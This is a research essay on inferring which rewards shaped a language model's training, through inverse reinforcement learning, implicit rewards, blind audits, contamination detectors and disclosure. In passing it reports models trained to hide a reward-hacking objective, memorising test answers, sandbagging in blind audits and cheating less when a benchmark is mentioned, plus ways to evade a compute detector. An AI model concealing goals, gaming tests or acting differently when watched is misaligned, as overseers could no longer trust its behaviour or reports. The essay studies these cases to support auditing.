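Meta's study helps explain why developers may find such rewards difficult. Han and colleagues warn that retention (whether people keep using the chatbot) is much harder to model than a heart because it doesn't depend on any single reply. They found that users whose rate of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. But the aggressive version raised the overall rate by only 0.028 percentage points, which would increase those odds by about 0.02% even if hearts caused people to stay.

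A model trained on retention might ask more questions, leave a story unfinished or suggest continuing tomorrow, the opposite of the heart-trained model's goodbyes. Both models would have learned from live use, so a search for a single "live-use signature" would miss at least one of them.

For an agent that runs a shop, the most distinctive behaviour would be giving up an immediate gain for a later one. It might refund a difficult customer today to win orders next month. A capable model told to maximise profit can work out this strategy without being trained to, so a test should only ask the agent to handle complaints. If the agent consistently protects future sales when the job lasts three months, but not when it ends tonight, it may have learned in training to pursue long-term profit.

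Deception timed around inspections would matter more for safety, but it points less clearly to a particular reward. Fable 5.2 cheated less when it was told about a benchmark, and no one has linked that behaviour to rewards from long-term outcomes. Training in sandboxes can also have wider effects. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* found that reward hacking led to severe misbehaviour on some tests, but not consistently across all of them.

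Distinguishing real profit from simulated profit would be even harder, since a developer could train an agent for three simulated months in a sealed system. Researchers could look for decisions where simulated and real customers react differently. A retailer could supply unpublished results from its own sales trials, and researchers could check whether the agent's choices suit the real customers or those in common simulators. An agent trained on real sales should do better with the real customers, but so might one pretrained on a lot of text about retail.

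## How reliably can a reward be inferred from a model alone?

Meta's researchers could trace their chatbot's farewells to the heart reward because they had set its weight themselves. Outsiders usually have only the released model and must infer the rewards from its behaviour. Even a perfect description of that behaviour may not identify them, because different rewards can produce the same behaviour and one reward can affect two models differently.

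### Why behaviour doesn't settle the reward

Suppose two developers train identical copies of a model to write programs. One uses a verifier that gives working programs 1 and broken ones 0. The other uses customer ratings, which are 3 stars for working programs and 2 for broken ones. Reinforcement learning responds to differences between scores, and the difference is 1 in both cases, so the two models end up the same. An outsider couldn't tell which developer had used customer ratings, however many programs they collected from each model.

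*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives the general result that if two rewards lead to exactly the same behaviour, no number of examples of that behaviour can distinguish them. This result is about the rule that assigns scores. The mix of reward sources is even harder to recover, because it depends on who or what produced the scores, and a unit test and a customer can give identical scores.

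A model's behaviour is evidence about its reward where the possible rewards disagree. If customers dislike slow programs and the verifier ignores speed, a model trained on customer approval should write faster programs than one trained on the verifier. But an outsider has to guess where the rewards disagree, and the difference will appear only if training included enough slow programs.

The starting model matters too. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives a formula for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the penalty on drifting from the starting model. If training works perfectly,

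new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

where β is the strength of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose β is 1, and plain answers earn 0. A reward of 1 for flattery then multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by about 2.72.

| Flattery before training | Reward for flattery | Flattery after training |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 73% |
| 10% | 1 | 23% |
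| 10% | 3.2 | 73% |
| 73% | 0 | 73% |

An outsider without the starting model can't tell whether a model that flatters 73% of the time was trained with a strong reward for flattery, a weak one or none at all.

Real training shows similar differences. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, rewarded two small language models for avoiding toxic text. On one test, the probability of toxic output fell from 12.4% to 6.7% in the 70-million-parameter model, but only from 23.7% to 22.2% in the 410-million-parameter model. The models differed in size, and training may have worked better on one of them. In a more extreme case, random rewards helped Qwen but not Llama.

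### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and searches for a reward that would explain it. For language models, researchers typically proceed as follows.

1. **Sample.** They give the same prompts to the model from before reinforcement learning and the model from after it.
2. **Fit.** They train a separate scoring model to give higher scores to the trained model's answers.
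3. **Compare.** If they know the true reward, they check whether it ranks new answers in the same order as the recovered one.
4. **Retrain.** They train a fresh copy of the starting model on the recovered reward and see whether it behaves like the original trained model.

In the 2024 experiments, the recovered rewards distinguished toxic from harmless text with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. But among the rewards from 60 rounds of fitting, Joselowitz and colleagues found eight that performed similarly well while assigning quite different scores. Some mainly rewarded harmless text, and others mainly punished toxic text.

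*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a more demanding version of the fitting step. The scoring model scores five answers to a prompt, one from the trained model and four from the starting model, and has to pick out the trained model's answer. Its probability of choosing an answer is exp(that answer's score) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all five. If the trained model's answer scores 2 and the others score 0, the probability of choosing the trained model's answer is 7.39 ÷ 11.39, or 65%, and fitting raises it.

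They tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with five known reward models. The recovered rewards agreed with the true ones on 86% of pairs of answers, and the average rank correlation was 0.87, where 1 means an identical ranking. When GPT-4 compared answers from retrained copies and the original trained models, it preferred the copies' answers 48% of the time, close to an even split.

The retrained model copied the behaviour impressively well, but a wrong reward that happened to produce the same behaviour would also have passed the test. Beigi and colleagues accept this and aim only for a reward that explains what changed. Such a reward can still expose a bias. In a model known to favour long answers, their method identified a preference for restatement, needless caveats and padded lists. It couldn't show whether that preference came from raters, a rubric or users.

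Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) deal with the ambiguity in *The Alignment Auditor* by estimating a range of possible rewards, which narrows as they add more pairs of answers. When they retrained a model on the reward from the first of five rounds, it avoided toxicity by repeating itself and breaking off mid-answer. Rewards from later rounds did not cause this problem.

The method was less accurate on helpfulness, which is closer to what chatbot developers reward. It ranked about 73% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and using a model eight times larger raised this by only 0.4 percentage points. A narrow range can also give false confidence, because the method covers only rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features of the text. If the true reward has another form, more data could narrow the range around a wrong answer.

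Inferring a reward would be harder still for frontier models. These experiments compared models from immediately before and after training on one reward. A developer that publishes a pretrained model and a finished one may have used both example answers and several rounds of reinforcement learning to get from the first to the second. Inverse reinforcement learning would fit a single reward to the combined effect of that training, including habits the model learned by imitation.

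### Why not read the reward from the model's probabilities?

Someone with the weights of both models might hope to skip the fitting. Rearranging the formula above gives an "implicit reward", apart from a constant for each prompt:

implicit reward = β × ln(new probability ÷ old probability)

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared this shortcut, called an implicit reward model, with explicit reward models, which have a separate output for the score. They trained both kinds on the same replies to opinion statements, with agreement as the preferred answer. Both ranked the original replies perfectly. On paraphrases of those replies, the explicit models were 100% accurate and the implicit ones about 2%.

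The implicit models did far worse than chance because raising the probability of one wording can lower the probability of another with the same meaning. Suppose training raises "I agree" from 60% to 90% and lowers "That's right" from 20% to 5%. With β = 1, the implicit rewards for the two phrases are +0.41 and −1.39, even though the developer wanted agreement in any wording.

The paraphrase test used four small models and a few handwritten replies. In larger tests, implicit rewards performed about as well as explicit ones, or better, when the subject changed from general chat to mathematics or code. They are still a poor guide for an outsider, because a sentence that has become less probable may express what the developer rewarded. *IR³* uses a separate scoring model, which ties the recovered reward less closely to particular words.

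### Blind audits

In a blind audit, researchers give a model a hidden property and ask other people or AI agents to find it. Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) used a model with a reward-hacking objective that researchers had trained it to conceal. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of four human teams found the objective. Four teams and one model are too few for a reliable success rate, and human teams can't repeat an audit once they know the answer.

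*AuditBench* therefore replaces the teams with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, and uses 56 models. These cover every combination of 14 hidden behaviours, two ways of teaching each one and two ways of training the model not to confess (14 × 2 × 2). The investigator questions a model, writes up to 25,000 tokens of its own, and then makes ten guesses, succeeding if any of them is right.

| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
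|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a second AI model that writes many text openings for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus changes to the target's internal activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Access to the model's internals helped only a little. Averaged over five tools that provide it, this access raised the investigator's success rate from 40% to 47% on the easiest group of models. On the hardest group it slightly lowered the investigator's success rate, and the average across all tools was only 22%.

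The investigator also misread good evidence. Some models had learned to pass impossible coding problems by storing the test answers. One tool picked up internal features related to the input formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Other models grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The investigator had summaries describing this, but diagnosed sycophancy. An outsider who made that mistake with a released model might then attribute the behavior to the wrong reward.

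Allowing ten guesses is generous, but a stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 would probably do better. Sheshadri and colleagues also point out that habits implanted so directly may be easier to find than those that emerge gradually in ordinary training.

An auditor can correctly identify a model's habit and still not know which reward produced it. *AuditBench* taught its behaviours through 3,000 example conversations or 40,000 invented documents describing them. Four of its models stored test answers, but none had learned this from a verifier, so an auditor who inferred a verifier reward from the habit would have been wrong about all four.

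None of these experiments tested whether auditors could identify a reward source. Researchers could test this by training ten copies of one model with different shares of verifier, rubric and live-use reward, then asking auditors to estimate the shares. The typical error in those estimates would show how reliable the behavioural signatures are.

### Detecting the training tasks

A narrower question is whether a developer used a particular task in reinforcement learning. If the developer used a public set of coding tasks with unit tests, a verifier probably supplied some of the model's reward.

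Most older detectors look for text to which a model assigns unusually high probability, because pretraining and training on example answers both make the training text more probable. Reinforcement learning with a verifier leaves little of this signal, because it scores the model's own attempts and never trains the model to reproduce the stored solution.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, use a different trace to detect whether a model has trained on a problem. They ask the model to solve the problem, then show it its solution and ask for a different one. At each word of both solutions they measure entropy, which is zero when the model is certain of the next word and rises as it becomes less sure. A model that has trained on the problem tends to repeat its first approach, so the two entropy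 patterns look alike.

The method ranked a randomly chosen training task above a randomly chosen unused one 70% of the time on one model with 7 billion parameters and 64% of the time on another. Guessing would give 50%, and the older detectors averaged between 42% and 59%. Limiting the method to the three most probable next words at each step lowered its score on one mathematics test only from 71.6% to 70.2%, so it could work through any API that reveals those words' probabilities.

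A detector of this quality is unreliable for individual tasks. It might flag 60% of the tasks a developer trained on and 30% of those it didn't. If the developer trained on 100 of 1,000 candidate tasks, the detector would flag 60 of those 100 and 270 of the other 900, so 82% of its flags would be wrong. It is more useful for telling whether a developer trained on a whole collection. In a collection of 1,000 tasks, it would flag about 600 if the developer trained on all of them and about 300 if the developer trained on none.

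The comparison is fair only if the collections are equally difficult and equally familiar to the model from pretraining. Tao and colleagues found that their detector worked considerably better on problems with weaker signs of pretraining exposure.

Other methods differ mainly in the access they need. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) uses only sampled answers, which cluster more tightly on problems the model has trained on. *LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) examines activations layer by layer, which requires the weights, and outperforms methods that use outputs alone.

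A reward can leave a very faint trace in a model. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers put 64 mathematics problems among 640 training prompts. The model's accuracy on those 64 rose from 14.1% to 17.0%, while its accuracy on 64 similar problems outside the training set fell from 13.2% to 8.8%. The final gap was 8.2 percentage points but could plausibly be from 0.8 to 15.9, and an outsider without the earlier model wouldn't know that accuracy on the two sets had been almost equal before training.

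Outsiders can also test whether a model was trained on a task only if they have the task. They can download public coding tasks, but they don't have a supplier's private tasks or the sessions of Cursor's users. A search for training tasks will therefore find closed reward much more easily than live-use reward, and counting the matches would overstate the closed share of the mix.

### What each level of access allows

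| Access | What an outsider can do | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| An API or chat product | Count habits, vary prompts and compare releases; test for training tasks, sometimes with word probabilities | How the model behaved before reinforcement learning |
| Open weights | All of the above, plus examine activations, control the standing instructions and retrain the model | How the model behaved before reinforcement learning |
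| The trained model and its starting model | All of the above, plus measure what changed and fit a reward to it | What produced the scores, and which training stage caused each change |

Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the weights of their flagship models, so outsiders can't inspect the models they most want to understand. Inverse reinforcement learning could in principle work through an API, since it needs only answers from the model before and after reinforcement learning, but the developer would have to offer the earlier version. Outsiders could instead compare two successive releases that shared a pretrained model, but the recovered reward would then also reflect new example answers used in training and anything else that had changed.

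Evaluators inside a laboratory could use checkpoints saved on either side of a training run, though reading the reward code would be quicker.

### Habits without a matching reward

A model that learned a habit by imitating another company's model, as MiniMax's may have done with Claude, belongs in the bottom row of the flattery table because it can keep the habit without being rewarded for it.

An outsider could look for odd habits that two companies' models share and check which model had them first. But if the companies bought tasks and rubrics from the same supplier, similar rewards could have taught both models the same habits.

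System prompts, the instructions a developer places before a conversation, can also create habits. An outsider can often check for this by comparing the chat product with the bare API. But a habit that disappears without the system prompt may still come from training. *AuditBench* trained some models on documents about a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, and these models showed the hidden behaviour when a system prompt told them they were PRISM-4. A tester might have missed the behaviour by never using that prompt, or wrongly attributed it to the prompt alone after seeing it disappear when the prompt was removed.

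Developers also test models before release and hold back some of those that misbehave. In the earlier invented example, noticeable flattery appears in 60% of models with live-use reward and 45% of the others. Without any filtering, the absence of flattery is modest evidence against live-use reward, with a likelihood ratio of 0.73 (40% divided by 55%). If developers discard nine out of ten flattering models, 87% of the released models with live-use reward don't flatter, compared with 92% of the others. The ratio rises to 0.94, so the absence of flattery is almost no evidence against live-use reward.

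Models that recognise a test are a problem for every method that relies on prompts. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind exercise by the UK's AI Security Institute and its partners in which some models underperformed only in certain conditions. Auditors classified one of five models correctly, and two of five once they could retrain the models. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less when a prompt mentioned a benchmark, which suggests that a released model can react to much simpler cues.

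If an outsider used only benchmark prompts for inverse reinforcement learning, the recovered reward would describe how the model behaves when it thinks it is being tested. Using prompts from ordinary work would reduce this problem. Users could donate past sessions, and researchers could check whether the recovered reward also predicts the model's answers in those sessions.

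## How should the indicators be combined?

An outsider can't identify a model's rewards from its behaviour, a budget, a job advertisement or a privacy policy alone, and so has to combine several weak clues. This works only for a claim precise enough to turn out wrong, such as that over 10% of the reinforcement learning compute for a developer's next flagship model goes to training on live-use or outcome reward. "The developer trains on live use" is too vague, because one small experiment would make it true.

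Even this needs rules for awkward cases. A reward model trained on users' ratings should count as live-use reward, even if it runs inside a sealed system. If an attempt carries several scores, the simplest rule is to divide its compute in proportion to their weights. In Meta's heart experiment, predicted hearts had a weight of 0.1 in the moderate version and 0.3 in the aggressive one, while helpfulness and safety together had a weight of 1.0. Predicted hearts would therefore get 9% of the compute in the moderate version and 23% in the aggressive one, and only the aggressive version would pass the threshold. The rule is crude, since a score that varies a lot between attempts has more influence than its weight suggests, but two observers would get the same answer.

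### Rating the indicators

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) proposed 14 measures of how AI is automating AI research and the consequences. They rated each measure for feasibility and for how sensitive companies would find the data. They argued that the measures work best together because their weaknesses differ.

Reward indicators need slightly different ratings. Discrimination is how far an indicator's likelihood ratio can get from 1. Delay is the time between a change in training and when an outsider could first notice it. Difficulty of faking is how hard it is to hide a reward source or invent one. Coverage is how many developers, and how much of their training, the indicator reaches. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence for each indicator.

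| Indicator | Discrimination | Delay | Cost of faking | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed account of live training | High: a developer without it has little to describe | Months: developers publish once it works | High to invent, nothing to withhold | Low: only Cursor has published a full one |
| Terms and legal filings | Low if they permit training, higher if they forbid it | Up to six months between EU summaries | High for a false statement, low for a vague one | High: most large developers |
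| Reinforcement learning's share of compute | Almost none: it leaves the reward source open | Months after release, if ever | Low: the developer can choose the unit | Low: a few developers |
| Environment spending | Low: developers with live training buy simulations too | Often ahead of training | Low: in-house work hides it | Medium: purchases only |
| Job advertisements | Medium if the duties include turning users' reactions into scores | Up to a year ahead of a release | Very low: rewording is free | Uneven: a few engineers can serve millions of users |
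| Gains on hard-to-check tasks | Low: rubrics can produce them | After release | Medium: instructions and choice of benchmark raise scores | High: any public model |
| Behavioural signatures | High for rare quirks, low for flattery | After release | Medium: a developer must find a habit to remove it | High for models, but few rewards have a known quirk |

Spending and job advertisements can appear early enough to help with forecasts about the next flagship model, but they are also among the easiest indicators to disguise.

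### A worked update

Suppose an observer starts at 25% and then learns three things about a developer. The probabilities here are invented, because nobody has measured them.

| Observation | Probability if the hypothesis is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment spending rises sharply | 40% | 50% | 0.8 |
| Job advertisements mention scores from users' reactions | 30% | 20% | 1.5 |
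| The developer credibly discloses a live-training project | 40% | 10% | 4 |

The disclosure gets a ratio of only 4 because a real project may still use less than 10% of compute. Cursor, for example, described its loop in detail but did not give the loop's share of compute.

A probability of 25% is odds of 1 to 3. Multiplying by all three ratios gives 1/3 × 0.8 × 1.5 × 4 = 1.6, and odds of 1.6 to 1 are a probability of about 62%.

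But multiplying is valid only if each observation would be equally informative after the observer had learned the others. The correct formula for two observations is

combined ratio = ratio for the disclosure × ratio for the advertisements *given the disclosure*.

If the developer placed the advertisements to staff the project it disclosed, it would have needed those engineers whether the project ended up using 3% of compute or 30%. Given the disclosure, the advertisements then have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the odds are 1/3 × 0.8 × 4 = 1.07, a probability of about 52%. If the advertisements describe a slightly larger team than the project seemed to need, a ratio of 1.2 might be fair, which raises the probability to 56%.

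A ten-point error is modest, but the same mistake can cause much larger ones. If five news outlets repeat one disclosure and the observer multiplies the odds by 4 for each report, the combined ratio is 1,024 and a probability of 25% rises to 99.7%. The safest practice is to group observations by their common cause and give each group one ratio. For example, SpaceX's purchase of Cursor and any later transfer of Cursor's engineers to Grok belong in one group, and flattery and emoticons in the same model belong in another.

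The result also depends on the observer's starting probability. With the advertisements left out, the same evidence raises a starting probability of 10% to 26%, and one of 50% to 76%. Observers who agree about every clue can therefore still reach different conclusions about the developer.

### How to treat silence

Economists have a standard argument that a company's silence is a sign of bad news. Suppose companies are spread evenly from 0 to 100 by how favourable some private figure is. If investors assume a silent company is average, at 50, every company above 50 gains by disclosing. The remaining companies average 25, so those above 25 disclose too, and so on until only the worst is silent.

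Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, add a cost of disclosure that the company knows and outsiders don't. It may come from competitors who learn from the disclosure, from lawsuits, or from the work of verifying the figure. A company with figure *x* and cost *c* discloses if *x* − *c* is at least *P*, the value that investors assign to a silent company. Investors set *P* to the average figure among companies that stay silent:

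*P* = E(*x* | *x* < *P* + *c*)

On the 100-point scale, if every company has a cost of 10, *P* is 10 and companies above 20 disclose. If half the companies instead have costs so high that they never disclose, *P* rises to about 42. An investor who ignored those high-cost companies would rate silent companies much too low.

Bertomeu and colleagues, using data on companies' earnings forecasts, found that disclosure costs were high on average and varied widely. The AI industry shows a similar spread. Hattingh notes in a legal commentary that Anthropic and OpenAI had already published summaries under California's training-data law when xAI was fighting it in court. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI's argument that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". In March, a judge refused to halt the law, according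 to Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports that xAI took its appeal to the Ninth Circuit on 18 November and that the court had published no decision ten days later.

The theory is also hard to apply to rewards because it assumes that everyone knows whether a high or a low figure is favourable. A large share of live-use reward might impress investors but alarm customers, so a developer that stays silent could be hiding a high figure or a low one.

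Silence should therefore get a ratio close to 1 and count only once. Applying the earlier illustrative ratio of 0.7 to each of four silent quarters would lower a probability of 25% to 7%, even though one company policy probably explains the silence in all four.

A developer's silence on a question is more informative if the developer used to answer it. Even then, the reason may be unrelated to rewards. The average score in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year, although the index also changed its questions and added companies. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* mentions that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4.

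### When developers know that outsiders are watching

A developer can mislead readers by leaving out information, even if everything it publishes is true. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a study of AI as a market where buyers can't judge quality, warns that developers can be selective about what they report in model cards and benchmark results. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) describes developers that answered only the least demanding questions on a topic. Similarly, a developer could publish a thorough account of its unit tests and leave out its users' ratings.

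Rewording job advertisements is even easier. In the earlier invented example, an advertisement for feedback engineers had a ratio of 3 (60% divided by 20%). If half of the advertisers with live-use reward switch to a title like "research engineer" with vague duties, the ratio falls to 1.5. The absence of an advertisement also becomes weaker evidence, with its ratio rising from 0.5 to about 0.88. An observer who kept using the old ratios would read too much into both the presence and the absence of an advertisement.

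Developers can also move environment work in-house and train away habits that outsiders have learned to recognise. They often do so for innocent reasons, such as saving money or fixing a chatbot that says goodbye too early. The indicator loses its value either way, so the observer doesn't need to work out the motive.

The best defence is an indicator that is hard to fake. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a power meter that detects the regular cycle of a large training run. In small-scale training, the only effective way to hide from it required 93–267% more compute to reach the same result. However, the meter can't show what scored the model's attempts, and no known indicator of reward sources is nearly as hard to evade. Reports from employees may be the closest substitute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues,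 2025) points out that large AI projects involve hundreds of people who could report a false declaration, and that whistleblower programmes need no new technology.

### Can anyone verify a claim about rewards?

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduces a way to check what data a model was trained on. The developer gives a verifier the training data, the code and checkpoints saved during training. The verifier tests whether each checkpoint has memorized unusually well the data it was supposedly just trained on, then reruns a few suspicious segments of training. The memorization tests can use as little as 1.3% of the original training compute.

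The method also requires the developer to fix a random order for the data in advance, which makes a fake history hard to construct. Developers can't do this in reinforcement learning because the model writes its own attempts during training, and Choi and colleagues explicitly exclude reinforcement learning. Baker and colleagues suggest instead checking that nobody generated the attempts in a way that would help a forger, but how to do this is still a research problem.

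Other proposals would provide evidence for parts of the claim. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes signed records of data, code and settings that apply to one exact model file. A signature proves who signed a record and which model it covers, but the record could still be false. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes chips whose records could support claims about how much reinforcement learning was done. Its companion paper, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), treats private verification of a model's training goals as an open problem.

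Live-use reward is difficult to verify because a customer's rating can't be reproduced the way a unit test can be rerun to see whether it gives the same score. The verifier would have to match the rating to the product's records.

An evaluator already working inside the laboratory would need only a modest sample. The evaluator could draw 1,000 attempts from the training logs, with each attempt's chance of selection proportional to its compute, and trace the source of each score. If 150 scores came from users or outside results, the true share would probably be between 13% and 17%, well above the threshold. This works only if the logs are complete. A developer could do its live training in a separate run and leave that run out of the logs, which is why Baker and colleagues treat undeclared computing as a separate problem from checking what a developer declares.

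### A quarterly record

Outsiders without such access can at least keep consistent notes. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that developers would update throughout a system's life, with a fixed update schedule, a list of events that trigger an early update, and a log of what changed and why. An outsider's record could include all three.

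| What to save each quarter | What would count as a shift | A likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording of statements about training | A new statement that users' reactions or real results score a flagship's attempts | "It learns from you" in an advertisement for a memory feature |
| Terms and EU summaries | The answer on continuous training changes to "Yes", or the terms newly allow training on business customers' feedback | A longer storage period; a change in who owns the product |
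| Job advertisements, their duties and whether anyone took the job | Several explicit feedback posts, filled within two quarters | New titles for old jobs |
| Suppliers' revenue and signs of in-house work | A developer buys far fewer environments, without building more, while its reinforcement learning grows | A move in-house; the end of an exclusive contract |
| Replies to a fixed set of prompts, through the API and the chat product | A rare quirk appears in both and persists in the next release | A new personality setting; a model that recognises the test |

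The observer should write down each threshold and likelihood ratio before looking at the new data, because it is too easy to find a pattern afterwards. An observer who tracks 20 unrelated habits, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in any given quarter. Lowering the rate to 0.25% per habit reduces that chance to about 5%.

A change in one indicator should prompt a closer look, but the observer should announce a shift only when two indicators with different causes point to it. The exception is a credible disclosure, which can justify an announcement alone. The observer should keep old probability estimates in the record so that anyone can check them if a developer reveals the actual mix.

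### A minimal disclosure table

A single table from the developer showing how much of the training each reward source accounts for would make most of this inference unnecessary. Gilbert and colleagues ask developers how they built the reward and how often they retrain, but don't ask for these shares. A hypothetical developer might report the following for its latest flagship model, using broad ranges to protect details.

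| Reward source | Share of attempts | Share of compute | Typical task length | Attempts live or simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Over 50% | Over 50% | 1–8 hours | Simulated |
| Rubric | 10–25% | 10–25% | 10–60 minutes | Simulated |
| Preference | 10–25% | 1–5% | Under 10 minutes | Simulated |
| Live-use, scored directly | 1–5% | 1–5% | Under 10 minutes | Live |
| Live-use, through a reward model | 5–10% | 1–5% | Under 10 minutes | Simulated |
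| Outcome | Under 1% | 5–10% | Over a day | Live |
| Live-use and outcome together | 5–10% | 10–25% | – | – |

The combined figure in the last row is essential. The separate ranges for live-use and outcome reward add up to anything from 7% to 20% of compute, so nobody could tell from them alone whether the hypothesis was true. The task-length column would help researchers test the safety argument about long-horizon reward.

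Developers' main objection would be confidentiality. Chan and colleagues rate the distribution of compute as highly sensitive, because it reveals a company's resources and research productivity to competitors. They suggest confidential reports to governments, with perhaps only industry totals made public. Those totals would show whether the industry was moving towards open-world reward, but couldn't be used to test a hypothesis about one developer.

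The table reveals less than that rating suggests, because it gives shares rather than absolute amounts and contains no prompts, formulas or user data. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) accepts that transparency can conflict with trade secrets, security and privacy, but argues that well-chosen disclosures can have very little downside. The outcome row is the hardest to defend on those grounds, because if a developer suddenly put 10% of its compute into day-long tasks with real results, competitors would learn that it considered the approach worth paying for. Publishing two quarters late would reduce the damage but also delay the warning.

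An auditor bound by a non-disclosure agreement could check the exact figures. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) recommends this where developers claim competitive harm, but warns that audits don't always replace public information. The auditor would also have to enforce common definitions. Otherwise, one developer could list a reward model trained on thumbs ratings under "preference" and another could list it under "live-use", so their tables would differ even if their training were identical.
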